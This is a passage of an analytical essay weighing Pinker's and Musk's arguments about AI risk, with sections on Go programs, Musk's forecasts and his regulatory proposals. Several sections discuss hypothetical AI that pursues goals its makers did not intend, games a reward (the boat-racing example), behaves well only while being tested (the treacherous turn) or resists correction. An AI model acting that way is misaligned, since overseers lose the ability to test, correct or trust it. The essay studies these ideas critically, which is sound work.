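Pinker's main argument, which doesn't concern cars, is that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence, he argues, is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. People want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains. A machine designed by engineers could just as easily resemble the shmoos, characters in an American comic strip who happily barbecue themselves for humans to eat. Pinker had made the same point in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that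 "being smart is not the same as wanting something."

Bostrom would agree with that sentence, because it is close to his own orthogonality thesis. Pinker is reassured that a clever machine need not want power, while Bostrom is alarmed that it need not care about people. Both inferences are sound, but Pinker's does not account for instrumental convergence. The pi machine has no goal of ruling anyone, but more computers would help it calculate, and people own the computers. Pinker's argument works well against the idea of a robot that wants to be in charge, and Musk invited that argument by talking about an "immortal dictator". It is much weaker against a machine that would harm people only because they were in its way, as road builders destroy an anthill.

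Pinker also discussed machines that do harm by taking an order too literally, such as an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town. He calls such stories "self-refuting" because the humans in them are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but silly enough to give it control without testing it, and the machine can rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant. He says that balancing conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install. He told Quillette that a system that chased one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid".

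This is hard to reconcile with his first argument, that goals are separate from intelligence. If they are, a machine could understand perfectly what its makers meant and still not aim to do it. A con artist, for example, needs to understand the victim's wishes very well, but doesn't aim to fulfill them. "Artificially stupid" fits the boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points without understanding what its designers wanted, but it doesn't fit a machine that understands what people want and pursues something else.

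Pinker's point about testing is better. Engineers improve most technology in small steps and correct it as they go. The researchers with the boat-racing program found its fault in a video game, where the crashes hurt nobody, and Pinker expects the rest of the field to catch its faults in testing too. He quotes Stuart Russell, who says that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. Russell himself takes the danger seriously, and he debated it with Pinker in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Bridge builders could also learn from centuries of collapsed bridges, whereas a failed superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

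A test is informative only if the machine will behave the same way later, and Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that. So a lot depends on whether the first serious failure of a very capable system would be small enough to learn from. Pinker assumed it would be, while Musk assumed it might not be, and neither had much evidence because no such system existed.

Pinker is most persuasive on how fast AI could advance. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of one domain, and he thinks a machine has to gain that knowledge by testing its ideas against reality. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. An AI designs a faster chip for itself, but then has to get somebody to make it in a factory with airlocks, special equipment and materials from all over the world. Pinker says an AI that wanted power would be "an impotent brain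 in a vat" without human cooperation.

This is a serious objection to any scenario in which a machine becomes unstoppable within an hour of being switched on. It doesn't rule out a slower scenario, because companies will make chips, write software and rent out computers for a customer who pays. A machine that seemed useful wouldn't have to force anyone to cooperate.

Pinker's advice about a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off is "Don't build one." That is sensible, but somebody has to make sure that every laboratory follows it. In his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, written for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker argues that technological doomsayers forget the laws, norms and institutions through which societies control technology. The public body that Musk had asked for at SXSW would have been such an institution, so the two men were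 closer on this point than their quarrel suggests.

Musk's distinction does not refute this wider argument. Pinker could have agreed that a car and a general AI were entirely different and still argued that people would design both with care. The best replies to him come from Bostrom, and the tweet touches on them only in its phrase about an open-ended utility function.

### A million times more compute

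Compute is the amount of calculation a machine can do. Musk put asterisks around "literally", so his figure is worth checking. The computer in a 2018 car could do about 10¹³, or ten trillion, operations a second. A million times that is 10¹⁹. One chip in today's AI data centres does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Basenor's *Musk Recruits for AGI at Tesla & xAI*, a 2026 post on a Tesla accessory seller's blog, puts xAI's Colossus cluster at about 200,000 chips.

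| Machine | Operations a second | Multiple of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Computer in a 2018 car | 10¹³ | 1 |
| One server with eight AI chips | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 800 |
| General AI, by Musk's figure | 10¹⁹ | 1 million |
| Colossus, with 200,000 chips | 2 × 10²⁰ | 20 million |

By this rough count, Colossus has 20 times as much compute as the general AI Musk described. His estimate was about right in scale and, if anything, too low.

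But the comparison is unfair because Colossus trains AI models, while the car's computer only runs already-trained software. A single eight-chip server can run many large language models and has about 800 times the car's compute. Tesla also trains its driving software on large clusters, so comparing training with training would shrink the gap too.

Compute is a poor way to distinguish narrow from general AI. A supercomputer that simulates the climate has vastly more compute than a car but can't write a letter. Chips also keep getting faster, so ordinary machines will eventually reach a threshold that Musk based on the cars of 2018.

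Musk was still right that compute mattered, and Pinker's view on this has held up less well. Pinker attributed AI's successes in the 2010s to "the brute-force power of faster chips and bigger data" and saw in them no better understanding of intelligence. "Understanding does not obey Moore's Law," he wrote, referring to the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That may be true, but more chips and more data widened the range of things a single system could do, whether or not its designers understood why.

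### An open-ended utility function

Musk didn't explain what he meant by an "open-ended" utility function. The most natural reading is a goal that is never finished, such as "make as much money as possible", unlike "drive me to the airport". But the distinction isn't always clear, because Bostrom's paperclip machine has a target of exactly 32 paperclips and can still go on checking its count forever.

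Schilling also suggests that narrow programs "do not get to change their objective". A Go program can get better at Go but can't decide to take up politics. That is true, but it doesn't identify what makes a machine dangerous. In Bostrom's argument, the machine does harm because it keeps its original goal and prevents anyone from changing it.

The phrase could also refer to how much of the world a system takes into account. A car's software deals with lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians, and it has no way to represent the oil price or the next election. This reading best explains the fear, but it has more to do with what a machine knows and can do than with how it scores outcomes. In Musk's earlier examples, for instance, the spam filter and the hedge fund's AI both had narrow goals, and they became dangerous because they could use any means to reach them.

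It is harder to say whether today's AI agents have such a function. An agent is a language model that can act, such as by running programs or sending messages, and that continues until it judges the task finished. Training uses scores to adjust the model, first to predict text better and later to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. After training, the agent receives an instruction such as "find me the cheapest flight to Lisbon", works on it and stops, ordinarily without scoring every possible future and choosing the best one.

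So a typical agent doesn't strictly have an open-ended utility function, but it is open-ended in a looser sense, because users can give it almost any task, including making as much money as possible, and leave it running. Training might also give a model lasting preferences that nobody intended. Such a model could behave much as Bostrom feared without having an explicit utility function, and someone who applied Musk's test literally would judge it safe.

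### Has the line held?

Neither of Musk's criteria for general AI would have identified the systems that came next. OpenAI released its first GPT language model in June 2018, less than four months after the tweet. Its basic training task was to predict the next word or part of a word in a stretch of text, a task as narrow as filtering spam. The training program adjusted the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely, and repeated this process an enormous number of times.

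Predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) draws on many skills, because people write about everything. Being able to multiply helps a model predict what follows "17 × 6 =", and being able to translate helps it predict what follows a French sentence and the words "in English". Larger models trained on more text picked up more of these skills, and their developers then trained them further to follow instructions. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown argued in a debate with LeCun that simple next-token prediction, on a massive scale, gives rise to a complexity that people perceive as understanding. The models' abilities are broad whether or not that understanding is real.

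"Narrow" can describe the task developers train a system on or what the system can do afterward. AlphaGo was narrow in both senses, but language models trained on a narrow task developed a wide range of abilities, which few people in 2018 could have predicted from the task. Musk may still be right that narrow AI poses no species-level risk. Knowing this is less useful, though, because a project that starts out narrow can produce a general system.

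Pinker's description of AI has aged at least as badly. In 2018 he called each system "an idiot savant", and he had good examples, such as a program that captioned a picture of an imminent plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. In *Possible Minds* he wrote that current AI could handle only problems in which, among other restrictions, "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". Language models now routinely work through problems in steps, and a single model can caption photographs, write reports and correct code.

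Musk himself has blurred the distinction between narrow and general AI. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2023 he claimed Tesla's cars had "a mind" and that the company had figured out "some aspects of AGI". Five years earlier, Morris had defended him by arguing that even a perfect self-driving car would have nothing remotely resembling a fully enabled mind. In March 2026, Musk said Tesla would be one of the companies to reach AGI, and probably the first to put it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form", meaning its Optimus robot. Molla notes in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* that he typically uses the term for technology smarter than the smartest human, which is close to digital superintelligence.

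Electrek treats these statements as hype, part of Musk's long series of missed AI predictions. If Electrek is right, the cars are still narrow AI and his reply to Pinker still applies to them, but his public descriptions of Tesla's technology aren't reliable. If Musk meant what he said, then from 2023 he was putting technology on the road that he no longer regarded as merely functional AI, and he can't keep using his 2018 answer.

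### Is general intelligence a coherent idea?

Some AI specialists shared Pinker's view that the idea of general AI was probably incoherent. Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, said in 2020 that there was no such thing as AGI, and in December 2025 LeCun, who was about to leave the same company, called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. LeCun said that human intelligence is specialised, and that people think it's general only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck" at it because brains don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves.

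Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis calls an intelligence general if its design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess. Musk wrote "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words.

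Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, and LeCun accepted that a brain could in theory compute anything. But LeCun denied that we can learn much about real brains from this theory, and simple arithmetic supports him. A grid of ten by ten squares, each black or white, can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10³⁰. A rule could sort these pictures into two piles. People easily learn a rule with a pattern, such as "pictures that look like the letter A". But almost all possible rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to remember which pile each picture belongs in, and no brain could store 10³⁰ answers.

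*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) replies to Hassabis and Musk by name. It argues that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is good at chess only by human standards. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. It concludes that a definition of AGI that covers everything is impossible to satisfy, and that one covering only what humans can do isn't really general.

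This is a fair complaint about the word "general", but it does little to answer the fear of AI. Sorting meaningless pictures into piles doesn't give anyone power over the world. A machine that could threaten people would need to be good at things like engineering, strategy and persuasion, and human beings already combine these skills well enough to dominate the planet. Fast Company (2025) reports a common objection to LeCun, that people are still generalists compared with a calculator. The same reply works against Pinker. In his book he attacks an AGI with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence", which may well be impossible, but Musk's argument needs only a machine that is much better than people across the skills that matter. Such a machine could be a contraption of gadgets, as Pinker says the human mind is.

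A person can also accept the concept of general intelligence without committing to a date for it. In January 2026, a month after defending the concept against LeCun, Hassabis said at Davos that AI at the time was "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and could also fill gaps where humans lack skills. A machine that met this definition would be very close to Musk's digital superintelligence. LeCun isn't afraid of it, but his reason doesn't depend on whether intelligence is general. He told the podcast that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things". This is Pinker's argument about motivation, and it doesn't address a machine that has no wish to dominate anyone but still has a use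 for what people own.

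## How soon did Musk expect superintelligence, and was Musk right?

Musk's warnings were urgent because he thought superintelligence was only years away. If it were a century away, governments could leave it to their successors. Musk's main evidence in 2018 was how well AI played a board game.

### The argument from Go

At SXSW, Musk said AlphaGo had taken "maybe six to nine months" to go from losing to reasonably good Go players to beating everyone. By his account, it beat the European champion, then the top South Korean player Lee Sedol by four games to one, and then everyone else. MedCity News has the fullest quotation. He then described AlphaZero, a later program that he said "literally reads the rules" of any game, plays it and beats a human. "Nobody expected that rate of improvement," he said, and he called AI's progress exponential. He was still using games as examples in 2019, when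 he told the Chinese businessman Jack Ma that a phone could "crush the world champion of chess", as Novet reports.

The published results support most of this, but Musk shortened the timeline and made the programs sound more versatile than they were. The table draws on *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) for AlphaGo Zero and on *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) for AlphaZero. AlphaZero's training times are estimates, scaled up from the time it took to overtake each rival.

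| Winner | Opponent | Result | Winner's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, at Go | 4–1 | Several months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee, at Go | 100–0 | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master, at Go | 89–11 | 40 days |
| AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version), at Go | 60–40 | About 34 hours |
| AlphaZero | Stockfish, at chess | 28 wins, 72 draws | About 9 hours |
| AlphaZero | Elmo, at shogi (Japanese chess) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | About 12 hours |

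AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee in March 2016. It didn't beat the world number one, Ke Jie, until May 2017, so the whole run took at least 19 months. MedCity News also reports that AlphaZero played itself for four hours before it defeated Stockfish. AlphaZero's rating did pass Stockfish's after four hours, but the version that played the 100-game match had trained for more than twice as long.

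Musk was right that AlphaZero had beaten a version of AlphaGo, but it was only the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. DeepMind had gone on to train AlphaGo Zero for far longer, and Silver and colleagues didn't repeat that longer training. Gonzalez, reporting the same talk, correctly attributes the 100–0 win to AlphaGo Zero.

"Any game" was the biggest exaggeration. AlphaZero had played three games, each with a separately trained network, and engineers had programmed in the rules. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. DeepMind had built a general method for learning board games, but each program it produced could play only one well.

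The method works like this. AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose settings are random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a guess at the result, v. A search then explores possible continuations, guided by those outputs, and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules settle the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

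(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the result was far off. The second is large when its moves differ from the search's, and the third discourages extreme settings. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Hours are a misleading measure of how quickly this happens. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its practice games, so four hours of training took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three days, according to Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input*. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play that many. The programs learned fast because they could practise on so many games, and not every task allows that.

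Whether the progress was exponential depends on the scale. Elo ratings measure players' relative strength, and a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, the one that beat Lee 3,739, and the fully trained AlphaGo Zero 5,185. The rating rose about 119 points a month between those two matches and about 76 a month from then until October 2017, so progress in Elo points slowed. But every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so even a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Musk could defend the word "exponential", though it would describe the odds of beating an older Go program.

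### What Go could show about other tasks

AlphaZero's training depends entirely on z, the result of each game. A game of Go always ends, the rules determine who won, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly and play it millions of times at no risk to anyone. Someone running a hospital has none of these advantages. People disagree about what counts as running one well, the results may take years to appear, and a bad experiment can kill patients. In Preliasco's account of the talk, Musk went from board games to general problem solving with a question that begins "What if", and gave the audience little more to support that step.

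Musk did make a forecast that tested it. In the same talk, he said that by the end of 2019 self-driving would cover "essentially all modes" of driving and be at least "100 to 200 percent safer than a person". Electrek's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk* reports the figure as two to three times safer, which is the same claim. Three months earlier, according to a listener's tweets in Huddleston (2017), he had expected full autonomy in two years and cars ten times better than human drivers within three.

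At the end of 2019, Tesla drivers still had to watch the road. The self-driving taxis Musk had promised had not arrived by June 2022, and Fortune (2024) described the technology as "still being refined" more than four years after the deadline. Electrek pointed out in 2018 that Musk had been saying since 2015 that full self-driving was about two years away. At SXSW, he admitted he was too optimistic about dates and said he was trying to "recalibrate".

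This failure counts against the argument from Go more than an ordinary late product would. Driving is a narrow task, Musk knew more about Tesla's progress than almost anyone, and his forecast covered less than two years. The failure is also what one would expect if Go is a poor guide to the open world. No simulator reproduces everything that pedestrians and other drivers do, and a company can't learn by crashing millions of real cars.

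DeepMind was more careful about what would follow. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems", such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. DeepMind later predicted the shapes of proteins with great success, but its system learned from structures that biologists had already measured, rather than by playing against itself. Its MuZero system, unlike AlphaZero, did not need to be told the rules. It mastered Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games, as Fortune (2020) reported, but these were still games with a score.

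The Go results mattered for Musk's argument because they showed that human skill is not a natural ceiling. AlphaGo Zero went far past it without studying a single human game. The results also showed that experts can greatly underestimate how fast AI will progress. MedCity News reports that experts had expected it to take at least another decade for computers to master Go.

The method also proved useful well beyond games. Developers now train language models partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which gives them something close to z. A program passes or fails its tests, and software can verify each step of a formal proof. AI has advanced especially fast in mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to run. Musk was right to expect fast progress, but AlphaGo explains only part of it. The broad abilities this training builds on came from predicting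 text, which he did not mention in his SXSW argument.

### "Less than five years"

Musk gave his boldest timeline to the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd in July 2020. The *Irish Times* reprint quotes him saying that we were headed for AI "vastly smarter than humans" and that the time frame was "less than five years from now". He said his confidence came from working with AI at Tesla. He added that this didn't mean "everything goes to hell in five years", only that "things get unstable or weird".

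Lieser's *Elon Musk Warns That AI Could Overtake Humanity in 5 Years* reports that Musk's "top concern" was DeepMind, which he said was building an AI that "crushes all humans at all games". He compared this to the plot of *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game. The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI had just introduced, came up only because it had alarmed Musk's partner, the singer Grimes. "Welcome to me circa 10 years ago," he recalled telling her. Musk was still judging the field largely by who was winning at games, but GPT-3 was a better clue to where AI was heading. Within three years, its successors had changed what most people meant by AI.

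Few researchers expected anything of the kind by 2025. More than 350 researchers surveyed estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, according to Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030*. Musk replied in June 2017 that it would probably be "closer to 2030 to 2040", because 2060 was "a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential" (Fortune, 2022). Three years later, he predicted that something at least as demanding would happen at least five years sooner than he had said in 2017.

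Even if AI progress is exponential, a forecaster can't predict when superintelligence will arrive without knowing the doubling time and how far there is to go. Musk gave neither. Suppose AI had 1% of some ability it needed. It would reach 100% in under seven years if that ability doubled every year, but would take about 33 years if it doubled every five.

### The score in July 2025 and December 2026

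In July 2025, when Musk's five years ended, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Some of the teenage contestants scored higher. Ordinary chatbots could answer hard questions within seconds in more subjects than any one person could master, including law, medicine and chemistry.

They were much less dependable over days or weeks. Earlier that year, Anthropic had let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude sold stock at a loss. It also once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer, a mistake that a person of average ability would have avoided.

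By December 2026 the gap was much narrower. AI agents could often complete programming tasks that would take an expert a day or more, and AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. People still ran the companies and laboratories that used these systems.

The verdict on Musk depends on what "vastly smarter than humans" means.

| Reading | July 2025 | December 2026 |
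|---|---|---|
| Far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field | Wrong | Still wrong, but much closer |
| Far better than an ordinary person at most desk work | Right for many short tasks, wrong for long ones | Largely right |
| Far beyond the best people in some important field other than games | Mostly wrong | Right in parts of mathematics |

The first reading fits Musk's words best because it is what he normally meant by digital superintelligence, and in that sense superintelligence did not arrive by his deadline. Using the third reading to call his forecast only slightly late would be too generous. Computers have been better than people at some intellectual tasks since the first calculators, so predicting that they would surpass people in one more field is a much smaller claim than the one he made.

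Musk overestimated how far AI would get in five years, but he was right that it would get much further than most people thought. Someone in 2020 who planned around his date would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who assumed little would change before the 2060s.

The prediction that things would become "unstable or weird" is too vague to score, though Dowd (2025), in *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*, was startled by a chatbot from Musk's company, an anime-style "companion" with blond pigtails and a baby-doll voice. Musk was right that everything would not go to hell by 2025, but few people had predicted that it would.

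### AGI by 2029, and a bet

In May 2022 Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. This was hard to reconcile with his forecast to Dowd that AI would be vastly smarter than humans by July 2025, since AI about as capable as a human should arrive first. Musk had in effect withdrawn the earlier forecast without saying so.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that he was wrong. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, set out five tests, of which an AI would have to pass at least three:

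- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

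Musk had not replied when Wadhwa and Marcus published the article. They thought he should either take the bet or admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. His silence is weak evidence about what he believed, since $500,000 meant little to him. The offer was still useful because it replaced a word that people define differently with criteria that a referee could check.

The two men described the AI of 2022 as "largely pattern recognition", with a giant gap between it and anything humanlike. Much of that gap has since closed. AI now produces computer-checkable proofs of difficult theorems, so the last test looks close to passed. Coding agents handle projects of the required size, though few human programmers would reliably meet the "bug-free" standard. Only the cooking test needs a body, and an AI could win the bet for Musk without passing it. His 2029 forecast is still open, and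 it looks much stronger than it did when they challenged it.

### Always about five years away

In March 2024 Musk posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. The next month he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would surpass any one human "around the end of next year". At the end of 2025 AI was better than every human in some subjects, but not in general ability. A few weeks later Hassabis said at Davos that human-level AGI was nowhere near. In January 2026 Musk predicted that Tesla robots that were "great surgeons" would probably outnumber all human surgeons by 2030 (Fortune, 2026).

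In an interview that *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026, Musk said that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years, after which it would do everything better than people "apart from being human perhaps". His words in the partial transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), were more cautious than the video's title, which says humans "will no longer be in control in ten years". Asked if he was sure of that, he answered, "I think it is unlikely". He evidently meant that people were unlikely to be in control, because he then said it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of something vastly smarter. When the interviewer reminded him of his 10–20% odds of disaster, he said only that the risk was "not zero".

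Musk didn't explain how to add up human intelligence. If he meant the total amount of thinking people do, ten billion copies of a program as clever as an average person would exceed it, even if no copy could do anything a person couldn't. His prediction would then mostly be about chips and electricity. If he meant that AI could solve any problem that all of humanity could solve together, his claim was far stronger.

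| Forecast made | What would happen | By when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | AI outperforms people at all tasks | 2030–2040 | Open |
| December 2017 | Fully autonomous driving | End of 2019 | Wrong |
| March 2018 | Self-driving covers essentially all driving | End of 2019 | Wrong |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Wrong on the natural reading |
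| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Open |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Wrong for all-round ability |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | Open |
| January 2026 | More great robot surgeons than human surgeons | 2030 | Open |
| July 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 | Open |
| July 2026 | People no longer in control | About 2036 | Open |

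Musk's predicted dates have moved, though less than a list of missed dates might suggest. Between March 2024 and July 2026, his date for AI to overtake all of humanity slipped from 2029 to about 2031, so after more than two years it was still roughly five years away. For even longer, he kept predicting that self-driving was about two years away. His date for AI to be better than people at everything was 2030 to 2040 in 2017, moved much earlier in 2020, and was back at about 2031 by July 2026.

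Every forecast in the table whose deadline has passed was too early. The forecasts aren't independent, since two are about the same cars and Musk seems to have reasoned similarly each time, but a forecaster who was merely imprecise would sometimes be too late. Fortune pointed out in 2024 that his forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. That could explain the forecasts about cars and robot surgeons, but it explains the Dowd forecast less well, because in 2020 he had no AI laboratory of his own to promote and was describing a danger. More likely, he took the fastest progress he could see and assumed that everything else would keep up.

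The researchers, by contrast, seem to have set their dates too late. By April 2024 many experts had moved their AGI forecasts earlier, and Hassabis had said AGI could come by 2030, according to Cheddar. That date is at the early end of the range Musk gave in 2017 and decades earlier than the old survey's estimate.

Musk's record on self-driving cars can be used to correct roughly for his optimism. In December 2017 he expected full autonomy in two years, but more than six years later it was still unfinished, so it took at least three times as long as he predicted. Tripling the timeline of his July 2026 forecast would put AI beyond the sum of human intelligence in the early 2040s. That may well be too late, because AI that works on a computer has improved much faster than AI that drives. Even so, most people now alive would live to see the early 2040s.

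## What regulation did Musk ask for, and could it have worked?

Musk's predicted dates were usually too early, but his case for regulation requires only a fair chance that superintelligence will arrive before governments are ready and that nobody will be able to repair the first serious mistake. From 2017 he asked for a public body that would study AI first and regulate it afterwards. He gave few details, and by 2026 he wanted rival companies to do most of the checking.

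### A committee, then rules, then an agency

Musk outlined his proposal on a Tesla earnings call in August 2017, a few weeks after he had alarmed state governors. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) prints the whole passage. Musk said a government should at least have "insight" into anything that puts the public at risk, which "is different from oversight". He said officials could decide on rules once they understood what was going on, and denied wanting to stop AI development.

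At SXSW in March 2018, Musk asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight" to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely. MedCity News reported that he was "not normally an advocate of regulation" and thought people should generally keep it to a minimum. He made an exception for AI because he considered the danger to the public so serious.

He was more specific with Kara Swisher that November. In the passage reproduced on NowComment, he recommends a government committee that "starts off with insight" by spending a year or two gaining it, then writes rules in consultation with industry.

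The last stage appears in his November 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts a podcast. Fridman asked whether the most promising way to escape the dangers of AI was more safety research, settling other planets or merging with AI. Musk said there was too little investment in safety, then added another option. According to a transcript, he wanted a government agency to oversee "anything related to AI", as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees cars.

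Musk described the same stages to Joe Rogan in 2018, but as a complaint about how regulation normally works. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says a new technology kills people, the public protests, there is an investigation, and years pass before "some sort of insights committee" is set up, followed by rulemaking and oversight. His plan keeps the committee, rulemaking and oversight but starts them before anyone dies. However, legislators usually act because the public is angry about deaths, and he didn't suggest anything else that would make them act.

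### The seat-belt argument

Musk's standard example of regulatory delay was seat belts. He told Rogan that carmakers had successfully fought a requirement to fit them for more than a decade, although the benefits were "unequivocal". He said a delay that long would be too late for AI: "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous."

Musk was about right on how long seat belt regulation took. Ford offered belts as an optional extra on its 1956 models, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. Congress passed a federal car safety law in 1966, and the government required belts in new cars from January 1968. Some states had acted earlier, and by 1964 most American carmakers were fitting lap belts in the front seats as standard.

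Musk's claim about the death toll is harder to defend. He told Fridman that "hundreds of thousands of people probably died" because the industry resisted. About 494,000 people died on American roads from 1956 to 1967, of whom perhaps 350,000 were travelling in cars. A seat belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front of a car by about 45%, so belts might have saved almost 160,000 lives if every car had had them and everyone had worn them. But as late as 1983 only about 14% of Americans wore one. At that rate the figure falls to about 22,000, and even this is too high, because a rule for new cars would have left the old ones without belts.

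So the longer delay was in getting people to wear the belts, and drivers were partly responsible for it. In 1974 the government in effect required new cars not to start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that Congress outlawed it within the year. Carmakers therefore had some reason to worry that belts would put buyers off, an expectation Musk called "obviously absurd". In the 1980s the industry even lobbied for laws requiring people to wear belts, because if enough states passed them it could avoid having to fit airbags.

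The agencies Musk wanted to copy have a different history, in which Congress acted quickly after disasters. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide fatally poisoned more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress created the FAA two years later.

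These cases weaken Musk's claim that regulation always takes many years, but they support his more important point that it tends to come only after a disaster, which would be too late for an existential risk.

The comparison with seat belts fails because engineers had invented and tested them, and counted the lives they saved, before regulators required them. Nobody in 2018 had an equivalent device for superintelligence. The committee would have had to work out what to require as well as persuade Congress to require it. That is a reason to start early, but also to doubt that two years would be enough.

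Musk told Axios that regulation was "slow and linear" while the threat was exponential, so the threat would probably win. The same objection applies to his own plan. If AI's abilities doubled every year, a committee that studied them for two years and then spent three more turning its findings into rules would be regulating systems 32 times as capable as those it first studied. The committee would have to keep studying AI for as long as the technology kept changing.

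### What the proposal left out

Musk did not settle which systems the agency would cover. The phrase he used with Fridman, "anything related to AI", includes spam filters and satnavs, which he didn't consider dangerous. His distinction between narrow and general AI would have been a more natural boundary, though language models soon crossed it. Lawmakers later used thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to measure, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to build more capable systems with less computation.

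He also didn't say what tests a system would have to pass. The FAA can test an airliner's wing because engineers know what loads it will meet in flight, and the rules require the structure to withstand one and a half times the largest of those loads. An examiner of a general AI doesn't know the equivalent conditions to test for. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, the machine may also behave well because someone is examining it.

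The agency's powers were vaguer still, because the three bodies Musk named to Fridman work in different ways.

| Agency | Before a product reaches the public | If it proves dangerous | The same approach to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | The company must show that a new drug is safe and effective | It can withdraw approval | Developers would have to prove that a model was safe |
| FAA | It approves each aircraft design | It can ground the aircraft | Officials would approve each model before release |
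| NHTSA | Carmakers certify their own cars | It can order a recall | Developers would release first, and officials would react |

The third approach is of little use against superintelligence, because a machine that resists correction can't be recalled like a car with bad brakes. Even the first two may come too late, since a very capable system could do harm inside the laboratory before anyone applied to release it. At SXSW, Musk spoke of confirming that everyone was "developing" AI safely, which implies inspections during development. Those would require more intrusive powers than any of the three agencies normally uses against software companies.

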